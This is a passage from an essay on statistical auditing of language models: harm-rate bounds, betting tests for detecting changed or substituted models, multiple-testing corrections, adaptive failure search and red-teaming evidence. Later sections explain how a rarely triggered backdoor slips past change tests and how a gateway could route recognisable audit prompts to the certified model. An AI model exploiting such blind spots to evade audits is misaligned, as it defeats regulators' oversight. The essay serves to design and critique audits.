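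By that standard, language models are easier to test than aircraft. An auditor can run many copies at once without waiting for ten-hour flights, so even 29,956 replies may be feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini noted that when faster computers make very long tests possible, other doubts become more important, such as whether the test equipment works and whether the "oracle" that decides what counts as a failure is right. In a chatbot audit the oracle is the judge, and an auditor who claims a harm rate below 1 in 10,000 needs a judge that almost never misses a harmful reply.

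Standards bodies have accepted a gap between the reliability they require and what tests can show. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Requirements have nevertheless become stricter. Littlewood and Strigini report that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had to fail at most once in ten million demands, and that the limit for a later reactor design was once in a billion.

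### What prior evidence can add

If testing alone can't support a claim, the auditor may want to count other evidence, such as the developer's record with similar models, and can do so with Bayesian statistics. The auditor writes down how plausible each harm rate is before the audit, which is called the prior distribution, and then updates it with the results.

Littlewood and Strigini show that a failure-free test proves little to an observer who starts by treating all failure rates as equally plausible. If the system runs for some period without failing, the observer should give it only a one-half chance of surviving another period of the same length. Likewise, an auditor who began with a uniform prior and then saw 299 harmless replies from the chatbot should put the probability of at least one harmful reply in the next 299 at about 50%.

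A strong conclusion from a short test therefore requires a strong belief beforehand. In one example, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours. Under one prior that allows this conclusion, the observer must have put the chance at 46% before the test, so the test raised it by only four percentage points.

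A prior meant to express ignorance doesn't avoid the problem. The uniform prior gives a 99% probability to harm rates above 1 in 100, which few people would believe of a commercial chatbot. After 299 harmless replies, it gives an upper bound of about 1%, nearly the same as the rule of three. The Jeffreys prior, also a standard choice, puts more weight on rates close to zero and gives about 0.64%, so roughly 190 harmless replies would be enough for a pass. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* treats this kind of conflict as a reason to use the information people really have. It also warns that bounds chosen for caution can backfire when used in further calculations.

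Adding the upper bounds for separate categories of harm can make the total bound too high. Suppose the auditor tests ten categories with 299 separate prompts each and sees no failures. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 1% in each category, so the ten bounds add up to 10%. But if the ten harm rates added up to 10%, a clean result on all 2,990 prompts would be almost impossible. The correct 95% bound on their sum is 1%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same objection to combining bounds from the rule of three in medicine.

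Zhao, Salako and colleagues, who study the road testing of autonomous vehicles, use a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a limited prior belief and then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits it. Suppose the chatbot's auditor is 90% confident, from earlier evidence, that the harm rate is at most 1 in 1,000, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The least favourable distribution puts the 90% probability at exactly 1 in 1,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 100. The auditor then needs 83 harmless replies, instead of 299, to be 95% confident that the harm rate is no higher than 1 in 100.

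The smaller sample is enough if the 90% prior is justified. But the 83 replies only raise the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, so most of the confidence comes from the earlier evidence, much of which will usually come from the developer. A regulator that presumes non-compliance to avoid taking the developer's word would lose that protection if it accepted the developer's prior. The method seems much more useful within the company, or when the regulator can check the earlier evidence independently.

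Auditors can treat doubts about the test itself in the same way. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, derive conservative bounds for tests without failures that include the assessor's doubt about whether the trials are independent. As a crude calculation for the chatbot, suppose there is a 10% chance that the 299 replies amount to a single trial, for example because a cache keeps returning the same stored answer. An unacceptable model would then produce a clean result 14% of the time instead of 5%, and even unlimited replies would only lower that figure to just under 10%.

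## Testing whether a certified model has changed

Suppose the chatbot passes its audit and the regulator certifies it. A year later, the regulator can examine it only by sending prompts and reading the replies. The developer may have trained the model further, replaced it with a cheaper one or rewritten the hidden instructions that precede every user's prompt. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a paper on fairness audits, examines what providers commit to when they change, replace or retire a model. Its checklist includes changes in how a provider serves the same model and cases where a different model answers under the same name.

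The regulator could repeat the original audit for the chatbot, because it has two numerical limits. Many behaviours have no agreed limit, so the regulator can only compare the current model with the certified one. The null hypothesis is then that their behaviour differs by no more than a tolerance. This presumes compliance, so alpha limits the chance of accusing a developer who changed nothing important. A false negative lets a model that has changed by more than the tolerance keep its certificate.

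### Betting on the difference between two models

Richter and colleagues designed their test for this situation. The auditor needs access to both the certified model and the current one, and starts with one unit of wealth. Each round has five steps:

1. Both models answer the same prompt.
2. A scoring function rates each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity. Call the certified model's score b and the current model's score b′.
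3. A small neural network, φ, turns each score into a number between −½ and ½. The network has trained only on scores from earlier rounds, so the auditor places the bet before seeing the result.
4. The auditor multiplies the wealth by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / e^ε, where ε is the tolerance.
5. If the wealth has reached 1/alpha, which is 20 for an alpha of 5%, the auditor reports a change. Otherwise the network trains again with the new scores included, and the next round begins.

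The network learns to give high numbers to scores typical of the certified model and low numbers to scores typical of the current one. If the two models behave alike, there is no difference for it to learn, and gains and losses cancel out. Dividing by e^ε reduces the wealth slightly in every round to account for the change that the regulator allows.

The test measures change by what Richter and colleagues call the neural net distance, D, which is the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network could achieve. D compares the whole distribution of scores, so it can reflect a rise in extremely toxic replies even if the average score stays the same. If D is at most ε, the expected factor by which the wealth is multiplied each round is at most (1 + ε)/e^ε, which is never above 1. The wealth is therefore an e-process, and the test is anytime-valid, with a false positive rate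 of at most alpha.

When the judge only labels replies harmful or harmless, the distance is just under the difference between the two harm rates. Suppose the certified chatbot had a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the altered one has 1 in 100, and each fails independently of the other. The best network gives 0.41 to a harmless reply and −0.41 to a harmful one. Before the charge for the tolerance, the wealth grows by a factor of 1.82 when only the current model's reply is harmful, shrinks by a factor of 0.18 when only the certified model's is, and stays the same when the labels match. With a perfect network from the start, Wald's approximation gives these sample sizes:

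| Tolerance (percentage points) | Average prompts until the auditor reports the change |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 700 |
| 0.2 | about 1,300 |
| 0.4 | about 10,500 |
| 0.5 | wealth tends to shrink, and about half of audits never report it |

By the same approximation, the betting test against the fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 needed only about 213 replies. A regulator with numerical limits should therefore repeat the original audit and use the change test only for behaviours that have no numerical limit.

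The last row of the table shows a gap in the guarantee that the test will eventually detect a change. Richter and colleagues prove that detection is certain if the network learns well enough that the average gain in log wealth, after the charge for the tolerance, stays above a margin that shrinks in proportion to √(ln t / t), where t is the number of batches so far. They treat this condition as achievable for every change larger than the tolerance, but that is true only when the tolerance is zero. With a positive tolerance, even a good network can't meet the condition if the change is only slightly larger than the tolerance. The average of ln(1 + x) is below the average of x, so the gain before the charge is always smaller than D, and the charge can exceed the gain even though D exceeds ε. In the example, the harm rate rose by 0.9 percentage points, and a tolerance of 0.5 was already too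 large. The regulator therefore has to set the tolerance well below the smallest change that the audit must not miss.

### Removing safety training from three models

Richter and colleagues first tried the test with zero tolerance on three small open models of the 2024 generation: Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Gemma and Mistral (7 billion each). They removed the safety training by training each model further on 50,000 instructions paired with unsafe answers, and saved ten checkpoints per model. Early checkpoints tend to differ little from the original, and later ones differ more. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection, and the scores came from Perspective API, which estimates what share of readers would find a text toxic.

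The test compared each checkpoint with the original model 48 times, using up to 2,000 prompts each time and an alpha of 5%. It detected a difference in almost 80% of runs even for the Llama 3 checkpoints closest to the original. It needed fewer prompts, often a few hundred, for checkpoints further away. Results for Mistral and Gemma were similar.

False positives were measured by comparing each original model with itself, using different random seeds for the two sets of replies. The false positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. Each of the ten altered Llama 3 checkpoints was also compared with itself. One set off a false alarm in 2 of its 24 runs (8%), and the other nine set off none.

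These experiments had too few runs to confirm a 5% limit on the false-alarm rate. Even zero false alarms in 24 runs would leave an upper confidence bound of 11.7%. The reason to trust the limit is the proof, and the experiments only show that nothing went badly wrong in practice. There were also too few runs to settle a comparison with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a classical test of whether two samples have the same distribution. When Richter and colleagues repeated that test after every batch of 25 prompts, it raised 4 false alarms in 72 runs, while the betting test raised 1. In theory, repeated testing produces more false alarms, but 4 in 72 is also an ordinary result for a test that keeps to the 5% limit.

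The detection rates are harder to apply to other models because no proof supports them. They depend on how much the altered model differs from the certified one and how quickly the network learns, so a regulator would have to measure them again for current systems.

### How much change to allow

Zero tolerance suits a regulator who wants to know about any change, but the test can then also flag a new sampling temperature or an update that improves the model. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) defines a behavioural shift as a change larger than a threshold that depends on the metric and the application, and uses 10 percentage points in an example. That threshold may be reasonable for accuracy, but a harm rate could rise from 0.1% to 10% without crossing it.

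Richter and colleagues derive their tolerances from changes that a regulator can judge directly. For toxicity, they ran Llama 3 with two ordinary sets of sampling settings and measured a distance of 0.0038 between the two. A tolerance of 0.0038 allows about as much change as a user could cause by adjusting the settings. As an example of a larger change, they measured a distance of 0.076 between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less.

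They then trained Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, such as translation, mathematics and writing code, and tested the five models at tolerances between those two values. All five became more toxic on average. One of them, trained partly on detecting stereotypes, was more toxic than the version trained to refuse less. At low tolerances, the test flagged all five models in every one of 24 runs with 4,000 prompts each. It flagged each model less often as the tolerance approached that model's distance from the original, as expected from the argument about the logarithm.

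For one of these models, the test raised an alarm in 3 of 24 runs at two tolerances that were larger than the model's estimated distance. Three or more alarms would occur in about 12% of such experiments if the true rate were 5%, so this is weak evidence against the guarantee. The alarms may also have been correct. The true distance is the best that any permitted network could achieve, and it could be larger than the estimate, which comes from networks with limited training. In a separate check, the estimates for two altered checkpoints kept rising until the researchers had used all the prompts. A regulator who writes "0.0038" into a rule would therefore also have to specify the network, its training and the number of prompts used for the estimate.

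A tolerance for harmless change can also be far too large. Another experiment tested whether a model's translations had changed by more than they would if users added a few worked examples to their prompts. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, adding examples produced a distance of 0.0072. With this tolerance, the test distinguished Llama 3 from Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, adding examples gave a much larger tolerance of 0.0604. The test then found no difference above this tolerance between Llama 3 and the larger Aya model in any of ten runs with up to 600 prompts, although Aya's average translation score was about 55% higher (0.1227 against 0.0792). Adding examples had raised Llama's score almost as much, so the difference counted as harmless by the chosen standard. A safety regulator who used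 this method would allow more change in a model whose outputs depend heavily on how it is prompted than in a steadier one.

All of these experiments also assume that the certified model is still available to answer new prompts. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the model with a fixed set of earlier examples, and in its experiments as few as 30 examples kept false alarms under control. Its guarantee is weaker because it limits how often false alarms occur on average, not the chance of ever having one. The guarantee is also approximate, though it becomes more accurate as the set of examples grows. If the auditor reports a change when the evidence reaches 20, false alarms are guaranteed to take at least 20 observations on average. To raise that average to 10,000 observations, the auditor has to raise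 the threshold to 10,000. Because the method watches a single stream of data, an alarm may also mean that users have started to ask different questions.

### Allowing for harmless rewording

Another way to allow for harmless variation is to list examples of it. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 whether the statistician Ronald Fisher was great, and allowed it to answer only yes or no. The model said yes 87.0% of the time when the question called him "RA Fisher" and 94.8% of the time when it called him "R.A. Fisher". With 168,700 answers to each version, a standard test rejects the hypothesis that the two rates are equal, with a p-value of practically zero. That result is correct, but no user would care about the full stops.

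The null hypothesis is that the new question's yes-rate lies within the range for a set of questions the user considers equivalent. The auditor samples questions from this set, asks each one many times to estimate its yes-rate, and does the same for the new question. The auditor reports a difference only if the new question's rate differs from that of every sampled question by more than a threshold. In one run with a budget of five million queries, the procedure selected 26 questions, about 192,000 answers to each, and a threshold of 8.5 percentage points.

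With dozens of wordings in the set, the test largely stopped reacting to the full stops. It still had high power to detect a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist" in the question about Fisher. It needed a larger budget to detect a change to "geneticist", which alters the meaning less.

The smallest query budget that brought the calculated limit on false positives below 10% was two million. The whole experiment used about 24 million queries, which cost only about $200 because the model was small and the answers were single words. The test needs so many queries partly because the bounds in the proofs are loose, so fewer might be enough in practice, but without the guarantee. The proofs also assume that the yes-rates of equivalent questions are spread evenly over their range, but the measured rates were not.

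A regulator could apply the same idea to a certified model by measuring its harm rate under every configuration the certificate permits and reporting a change only when the current rate falls outside the range of those measurements. The developer would then have a strong incentive to get as many configurations permitted as possible.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a test of whether a change to the prompt or the model alters the meaning of free-form replies. The auditor collects an equal number of replies before and after the change, and a separate program turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The auditor then measures how similar the original replies are to each other and to the new ones, and calculates how much these two sets of similarities differ. To check whether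 chance could explain the difference, the auditor shuffles the "before" and "after" labels many times and counts how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large. If the change had no effect, every shuffle is equally plausible, so the false-positive rate stays within its limit even for small samples.

This test ignores rewording that doesn't change the similarities, but it has no tolerance for small differences, so with many replies it will flag trivial ones. With few replies, it can miss large differences. Rauba and colleagues compared eight models with GPT-4 on the same prompt. Only Llama-3.1-8B and the tiny SmolLM-135M differed significantly, each with a p-value of 0.02. Their conference poster reports a p-value of 0.10 for GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. A regulator who took "no significant difference" to mean "same model" would have accepted GPT-2 in place of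 GPT-4.

They also changed details in patients' records and checked whether the models' medical recommendations changed. Some details, such as the name, shouldn't affect the recommendation, and others, such as cholesterol, should. With the threshold set so that at most 5% of the irrelevant changes counted as detections, the best of eight models showed a detectable response to only 23% of the relevant ones. That figure reflects both the test's power and the models' failure to respond, and the experiment can't separate the two.

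### Checking for a substituted model

The regulator may instead want to know whether the interface still runs the certified model. Zhang and colleagues built IRIS to detect a similar problem in commercial services, where a gateway may substitute a cheaper model for the advertised one. The auditor asks the model for random digits or short random strings. Language models are poor at producing randomness, and their biases differ, so a classifier can learn which replies are untypical of the advertised model.

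If the gateway diverts only a share s of its requests, most replies are genuine. Suppose the substitute gives an untypical reply with probability q and the advertised model almost never does. To keep the chance of seeing no untypical reply at or below δ, the auditor needs about

n = ln(1/δ) / (s × q)

queries. For a gateway that diverts 10% of requests to a substitute with q = 0.5, a 5% miss rate takes about 60 queries. One untypical reply is then enough for an accusation, provided the advertised model gives such replies less than about once in 1,200 queries. If the two models' replies overlap heavily, a single reply proves little, and the number of queries grows with 1/s² instead of 1/s. Halving the diverted share then quadruples the cost.

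Zhang and colleagues collected replies from 17 models through a commercial gateway and mixed them to imitate requests being diverted to a substitute model. With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, the audit detected the substitute 85% of the time on average, with a false-positive rate of 1.7%. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The researchers excluded the other 54 because their replies were too alike, and many of those pairs were closely related models. If the audit never caught a substitute in the excluded pairs, the average over all 272 would be 68%. Those pairs may be the important ones for a safety regulator, because retraining a certified model produces a close relative of it.

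*SLICE* (2026) reuses two of the IRIS prompts in a sequential test with 28,000 replies per model for each prompt. The two models it compares reply so differently that a single reply is strong evidence of which model answered. As in IRIS's main experiment, the replies are real but the diversion is simulated.

Newer models have similar habits. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with five prompts that ask for a choice from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. They report high detection rates across 240 pairs of models when one completely replaced the other. An audit takes 250 requests and costs an estimated 0.3 to 4.8 US cents for the four models they priced, not counting the stored replies from the trusted source.

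Their null hypothesis is exact equality, and for some models even minor changes to the hidden instructions or sampling settings led to a rejection, although the model was the same. IRIS has a related problem. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open model, the test distinguished 14 of 15 pairs because the providers ran the model with different numerical precision or software. This result doesn't show whether such differences matter for safety. A developer could also weaken a model's refusals without much effect on how it picks random digits. Testing identity takes few resources, but a regulator who cares about harm also has to test harmful behaviour.

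### Changes that ordinary prompts don't reveal

Richter and colleagues acknowledge that their test isn't designed to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. This is because the null hypothesis concerns average behaviour over a population of prompts. If a fraction f of those prompts contains the trigger and the current model behaves like the certified one on the rest, the distance between the two models is less than f. With the tolerance of 0.0038 from the toxicity experiment, a backdoor triggered by fewer than about 1 prompt in 260 therefore counts as no change, however dangerous its replies are.

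Zero tolerance helps only if the trigger appears in the audited prompts. Suppose it appears in one prompt in a million. A round can't quite double the auditor's wealth, so even a perfect network needs at least five triggered prompts to raise it from 1 to 20 on their evidence alone. Collecting five takes five million prompts on average. If the trigger is a secret password that no ordinary user would type, the two models' scores have the same distribution on the audited population. The null hypothesis is then true, and the test will raise an alarm at most 5% of the time, even with unlimited data.

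Miao and colleagues warn that a provider's gateway could also inspect incoming prompts, send anything that looks like an audit question to the advertised model, and send everything else to a cheap substitute. Requests for random digits are easy to recognise as audit questions. Prompts drawn from real user traffic are much harder to detect, but they will rarely contain a secret trigger.

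## Audits that choose their prompts as they go or test many things at once

So far, the auditor has tested one harm rate on prompts drawn at random from a fixed population. In practice, auditors usually check many kinds of harm at once, and an auditor who gets a bad reply about drug doses will often ask more questions about them. Both habits are sensible ways to look for problems, but with either one, the ordinary test no longer keeps the false positive rate within 5%.

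### Twenty tests at 5%

Suppose an auditor runs 20 independent tests on a compliant model, each with a false-positive rate of 5%. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Statisticians call this chance the family-wise error rate. Suppose the regulator applies the chatbot's two limits separately to 20 categories of harm. The auditor collects 1,000 replies in each category and reports a breach if four or more are harmful. The exact test's actual false-positive rate is 1.9% in each category, so an audit of a model at the acceptable limit in every category reports at least one breach 32% of the time. The rate is the same if the auditor publishes only the worst category, because the worst of the 20 reaches the cut-off whenever any of them does.

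Cen and Alur warn that using fresh data for each test doesn't solve this, and that reusing data across audits also breaks the basic guarantees. The problem gets worse when the number of audits is unknown in advance or depends on earlier results.

Under a presumption of non-compliance, an auditor who certifies a model only if it passes in all 20 categories needs no correction for false certification. A model that is unacceptable in one category passes that category's test at most 5% of the time, however many other tests there are. But requiring 20 passes makes good models more likely to be refused certification. Under the plan that allows no harmful replies in 299, a model at the acceptable limit in every category passes all 20 tests only 0.25% of the time. If the auditor instead draws 1,000 replies per category and allows four harmful ones, the same model passes all 20 tests 93% of the time.

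### What the corrections cost

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each one has to be significant at 0.25% instead of 5%. The chance of at least one false positive is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% even if the tests are correlated. An auditor who doesn't know how many tests there will be can halve the allowance each time, for example, with 2.5% for the first test, 1.25% for the second and so on, and the total will never exceed 5%.

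The auditor can also use the first batch of replies only to choose a suspect category, then test that category on a new batch, called a held-out confirmation set. The auditor tests only one category on the new batch, so the test needs no correction for multiple testing, but replies from the first batch don't count towards it.

The table compares these options for the 20 categories. The last column assumes that one category has a harm rate of 1 in 100 and the rest have 1 in 1,000.

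| Plan | Total replies | Chance of any false alarm if all categories are acceptable | Chance of missing the bad category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction: 1,000 per category, cut-off 4 | 20,000 | 32% | 1.0% |
| Bonferroni: 1,000 per category, cut-off 6 | 20,000 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| Bonferroni: 1,300 per category, cut-off 6 | 26,000 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Search 300 per category, then test the worst on 1,000 new replies | 7,000 | 1.9% | 27% |

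The Bonferroni correction requires 30% more replies here, which is a small increase for 20 tests. The held-out plan uses far fewer replies, but it often misses the bad category because 300 replies are too few to pick it out reliably. If the auditor does pick it, the second stage almost always confirms it.

A third approach is to accept some false alarms but limit the false discovery rate, which is the proportion of reported problems that are false, averaged over many audits. An audit that reports nothing counts as zero. Auditors usually control this rate with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The auditor chooses a permitted false discovery rate q, sorts the L p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most q × r/L, and reports the first r problems.

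Suppose one of the chatbot's categories gives six harmful replies in 1,000, two give five, and the others give three or fewer. The p-values for the first three are 0.06%, 0.36% and 0.36%. Only the first is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.25%. With q at 5%, the Benjamini–Hochberg limit for the third p-value is 0.75%, so the auditor reports all three categories. This finds more problems without collecting more replies, but the guarantee is weaker and depends on the tests being independent or correlated in suitable ways. A team choosing what to investigate next can accept one false lead in 20, but a company accused in a public report would probably prefer Bonferroni.

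### Following up a bad reply

Suppose a chatbot always gives a harmful reply to questions about one particular drug and never otherwise, and 1 in 1,000 prompts concern that drug. Its harm rate is then 1 in 1,000, which is exactly the acceptable limit. An auditor draws prompts at random but follows any harmful reply with three more questions about the same drug. A single random prompt about the drug therefore leads to four harmful replies, enough to report a breach. Within 1,000 replies, this happens in 63% of audits, compared with 1.9% if every prompt is drawn at random.

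The betting test doesn't help here. It allows the auditor to stop at any time, but it assumes that the next reply has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, whatever came before. After the first harmful reply, this auditor chooses a prompt that always produces a harmful reply.

Cen and Alur point out that choosing inputs based on earlier replies can raise an audit's power at the same false-positive rate, so it would be a pity to forbid such follow-ups. Zhou and colleagues allow them by changing the null hypothesis to cover every group of prompts the auditor might choose.

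### A null hypothesis for the model and one for the auditor

Zhou and colleagues score each answer as correct or incorrect. They define a failure mode as a group of inputs that makes up at least a share ε of the population (5% in their experiments) and on which the system's accuracy is below a threshold q. They then test two null hypotheses.

The null hypothesis is that the model has no failure mode, meaning that every group of at least the minimum size has an accuracy of q or more. In each round, the auditor picks a group using everything learned so far, draws an input at random from that group and scores the answer. The auditor then multiplies its wealth by the probability of that score at some accuracy below q, divided by the probability at q. If q is 85% and the auditor bets on an accuracy of 60%, a wrong answer multiplies the wealth by 0.40/0.15 = 2.67 and a right one by 0.60/0.85 =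 0.71. If the null hypothesis is true, this bet is not profitable on average for any permitted group, so the auditor can choose among those groups in any way. The wealth is an e-process, and the auditor reports a failure mode when the wealth reaches 20.

This works only if the groups are large enough and the auditor samples randomly within them. The chatbot that fails on one drug has no failure mode by this definition, because the drug accounts for 0.1% of prompts and the smallest permitted group is 5%. The guarantee no longer holds if the auditor handpicks the most suspicious question in each group.

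The auditor's null hypothesis is that the search strategy will work, meaning that by round m at the latest, and in every round after that, the groups the auditor picks will have an accuracy below q. The auditor sets the budget m in advance. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully reject this hypothesis before round m. A strategy that has found nothing by round 30 could still find a failure mode at round 40, and until then its record looks the same as that of a strategy that never finds one.

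Starting at round m with one unit of wealth, the auditor bets in the opposite direction, that the accuracy is above q. If the auditor bets on an accuracy of 95%, each right answer multiplies the wealth by 1.12 and each wrong one by 0.33, so 27 right answers in a row are enough to reach 20. The auditor then rejects the null hypothesis that the accuracy is at most q and declares the audit passed.

The auditor can run both tests at 5% without a Bonferroni correction. If the model has no failure mode, no strategy can find one, so the two null hypotheses can't both be true. The auditor therefore has at most one true null hypothesis to reject by mistake.

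A pass shows only that this strategy didn't settle on a failing group. Strictly, it shows only that at least one group picked after round m met the threshold, so an auditor who keeps asking easy questions will pass almost any model.

A pass is evidence about the model itself if the auditor's strategy is what Zhou and colleagues call asymptotically consistent. Under such a strategy, whenever a failure mode exists, the model's accuracy on the groups the auditor picks eventually falls below q. One example is to sample at random while training a predictor of where the system fails. Others come from research on bandit problems, in which a gambler tries to find the best of many slot machines while playing them. As m grows without limit, a consistent strategy makes the auditor's null hypothesis the exact opposite of the model's, so a pass certifies that the model has no failure mode.

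That result has the same weakness as consistency in the exact binomial test, because it doesn't establish how large m has to be. If a consistent strategy needs 4,000 questions and the auditor can ask only 40, the audit can still pass a bad model nearly every time. I would therefore take a pass at any practical number of questions to show only that the search found no fault, unless the auditor has measured how quickly the strategy finds faults of the relevant size.

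### Results on science questions and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues first tried the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85%. In the degraded versions, accuracy on chemistry questions fell to between 25% and 77%, depending on the version and the level of the question. A small neural network learned from each new label which questions the system was likely to get wrong, and the auditor tested those next. Each audit could use up to 250 labels, with m set at 40, and the researchers ran 100 audits per setting.

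When there was no failure mode, none of the methods reported one. Zero false alarms in 100 audits gives an upper confidence bound of 2.95% on the false alarm rate, which is within the 5% limit. But this was an easy test, because the sound version's chemistry accuracy was 92% to 96%, well above the threshold.

The adaptive auditor found the degraded chemistry questions much more often than two strategies fixed in advance. One sampled evenly across known groups, and the other learned where to look from 30 extra examples and then stopped. Both often passed a degraded system. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, since the system did pass those particular audits, but warn that readers could mistake them for proof of robustness.

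The bet gave the best results when the auditor estimated the failing group's accuracy from past answers, instead of fixing it in advance, and spread the starting money over many possible starting rounds. Spreading the money kept the auditor from losing all of it while still learning where to look.

The fastest audits took 15 to 25 labels, but the auditor already knew which questions the system failed on. Similarly, the bet on 60% takes about 16 answers on average, by Wald's approximation, if the true accuracy in the group is 60%. So 20 labels can be enough to prove a large fault once the auditor knows which questions to test, but finding those questions takes more labels.

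The second experiment used a real system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, so an audit of average accuracy would have passed it. But agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and 11 categories fell below the 83% threshold. Over 40 repetitions, the adaptive auditor concentrated on the weak categories, and the refined bet again did best among the methods that used no prior information about the faults.

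If the auditor or a language model has to write the test questions, the conclusions apply to the kinds of questions that writer tends to produce. A failure mode found this way may affect less than 5% of real use, and a pass may only mean that the test left out the difficult cases.

### Testing patterns against decoys

An auditor may search an existing set of labelled answers for patterns, such as more errors on long questions. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) tests a procedure called JANUS that checks such patterns before anyone reports them. The auditor lists yes/no properties of the questions in advance and splits the questions into a discovery set and a holdout set. For each property, the auditor computes the error rate on questions that have it minus the rate on questions that don't.

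To see how large a difference chance can produce, the auditor makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes/no labels among the discovery questions. A decoy applies to as many questions as the real property but has no connection with the errors. If 5 of 100 decoys exceed some cut-off, about 5% of the real properties should exceed it by chance too. JANUS picks the lowest cut-off at which the number of properties expected to exceed it by chance is at most 10% of the number of real properties that do. A property that passes must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the same direction on the holdout set.

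Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the errors themselves 50,000 times, so that any pattern found had to be false. They used the answers of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to three sets of questions, and compared JANUS with Benjamini–Hochberg at a q of 10%:

| Questions | Properties tested | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS, after holdout | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini–Hochberg, after holdout |
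|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table look-ups written for the study | 10 | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

The percentages are the share of shuffled audits with at least one false report. JANUS did badly on LongBench v2 partly because it used only 100 decoys for 41 properties. The largest real difference can easily exceed all 100 decoys by chance, and JANUS then estimates that none of its findings are false. In a separate run, the share of audits with a false report after the holdout check fell from 16.8% with 41 decoys to 8.4% with 100, 5.2% with 200 and 3.7% with 1,000. Decoys need no new replies from the model, so there is little reason to use only a few. Even with 1,000, JANUS raised more false alarms than Benjamini–Hochberg did with the same holdout check, and Repantis and colleagues don't claim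 that it is better.

The holdout check also shows how searching inflates the differences found. In the discovery set of an earlier split of the LongBench v2 data, one property was associated with an error rate 36 percentage points lower. In the holdout set, the difference was 5 points.

JANUS confirmed six patterns in the table look-ups, where questions that needed a long chain of look-ups had an error rate of 65%, compared with 7.5% for the rest. It confirmed none in the other two sets, but those audits were unlikely to detect a moderate effect. In simulations with the same sample sizes (115 to 160 questions), JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 points at most 1.0% of the time, 10 points at most 3.7%, and 15 points at most 9.7%. For JANUS to confirm a difference 80% of the time, it had to be 36 or 37 points in two of the settings and 46 or 47 in the third. At the LongBench v2 settings,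 JANUS confirmed a real 15-point difference in 3.8% of simulations, less often than it reported at least one false pattern when no real pattern existed.

Larger samples would help, within limits. To detect a rise in the error rate from 40% to 50% with 80% power, a single two-sided test needs about 385 questions in each group, and a Bonferroni correction for 41 properties raises this to about 810. But a real difference below 10 percentage points will usually fail the holdout check however many questions the audit uses, because the check requires an observed difference of at least 10 points.

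### What a successful search proves

Red teaming means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures. If a red team gets a model to write instructions for a weapon and can reproduce the result, it has proved that the model can write them. The main remaining doubt is whether the output is what the red team thinks it is.

An audit that searches for failures doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use. If a red team finds 30 harmful replies in 200 attempts, the 15% rate depends on the team's skill and persistence as much as on the model. Ordinary users might meet the same failure once in 100 conversations or once in 100 million. To estimate the harm rate, the auditor has to draw new prompts from the population of interest, or know how much more likely each prompt was to come up in the search than in ordinary use.

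A developer who keeps finding new kinds of failure also has to decide when to stop looking. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that the next output contains a new kind of failure. The developer runs tasks drawn from expected use and bets that this probability is below some value u. Each output without a new kind of failure increases the wealth slightly, and each new kind reduces it. In the simplest version, with u at 1 in 100, about 300 outputs in a row without a new kind of failure multiply the wealth by 20.

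The probability itself falls as the developer discovers failures, so in the full method the developer spreads the money over many starting points, much as in the search for failure modes. The bound is anytime-valid, so the developer can stop as soon as it is low enough. It limits how often new kinds of failure will appear but not how bad they will be.

### What a failed search proves

When a red team finds nothing, the result counts only as much as the team's chance of finding the fault if it were there. Kaur writes q₁ for the probability that the search produces a harmful output from an unsafe model and q₀ for the same probability with an acceptable one. One failed search multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

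(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

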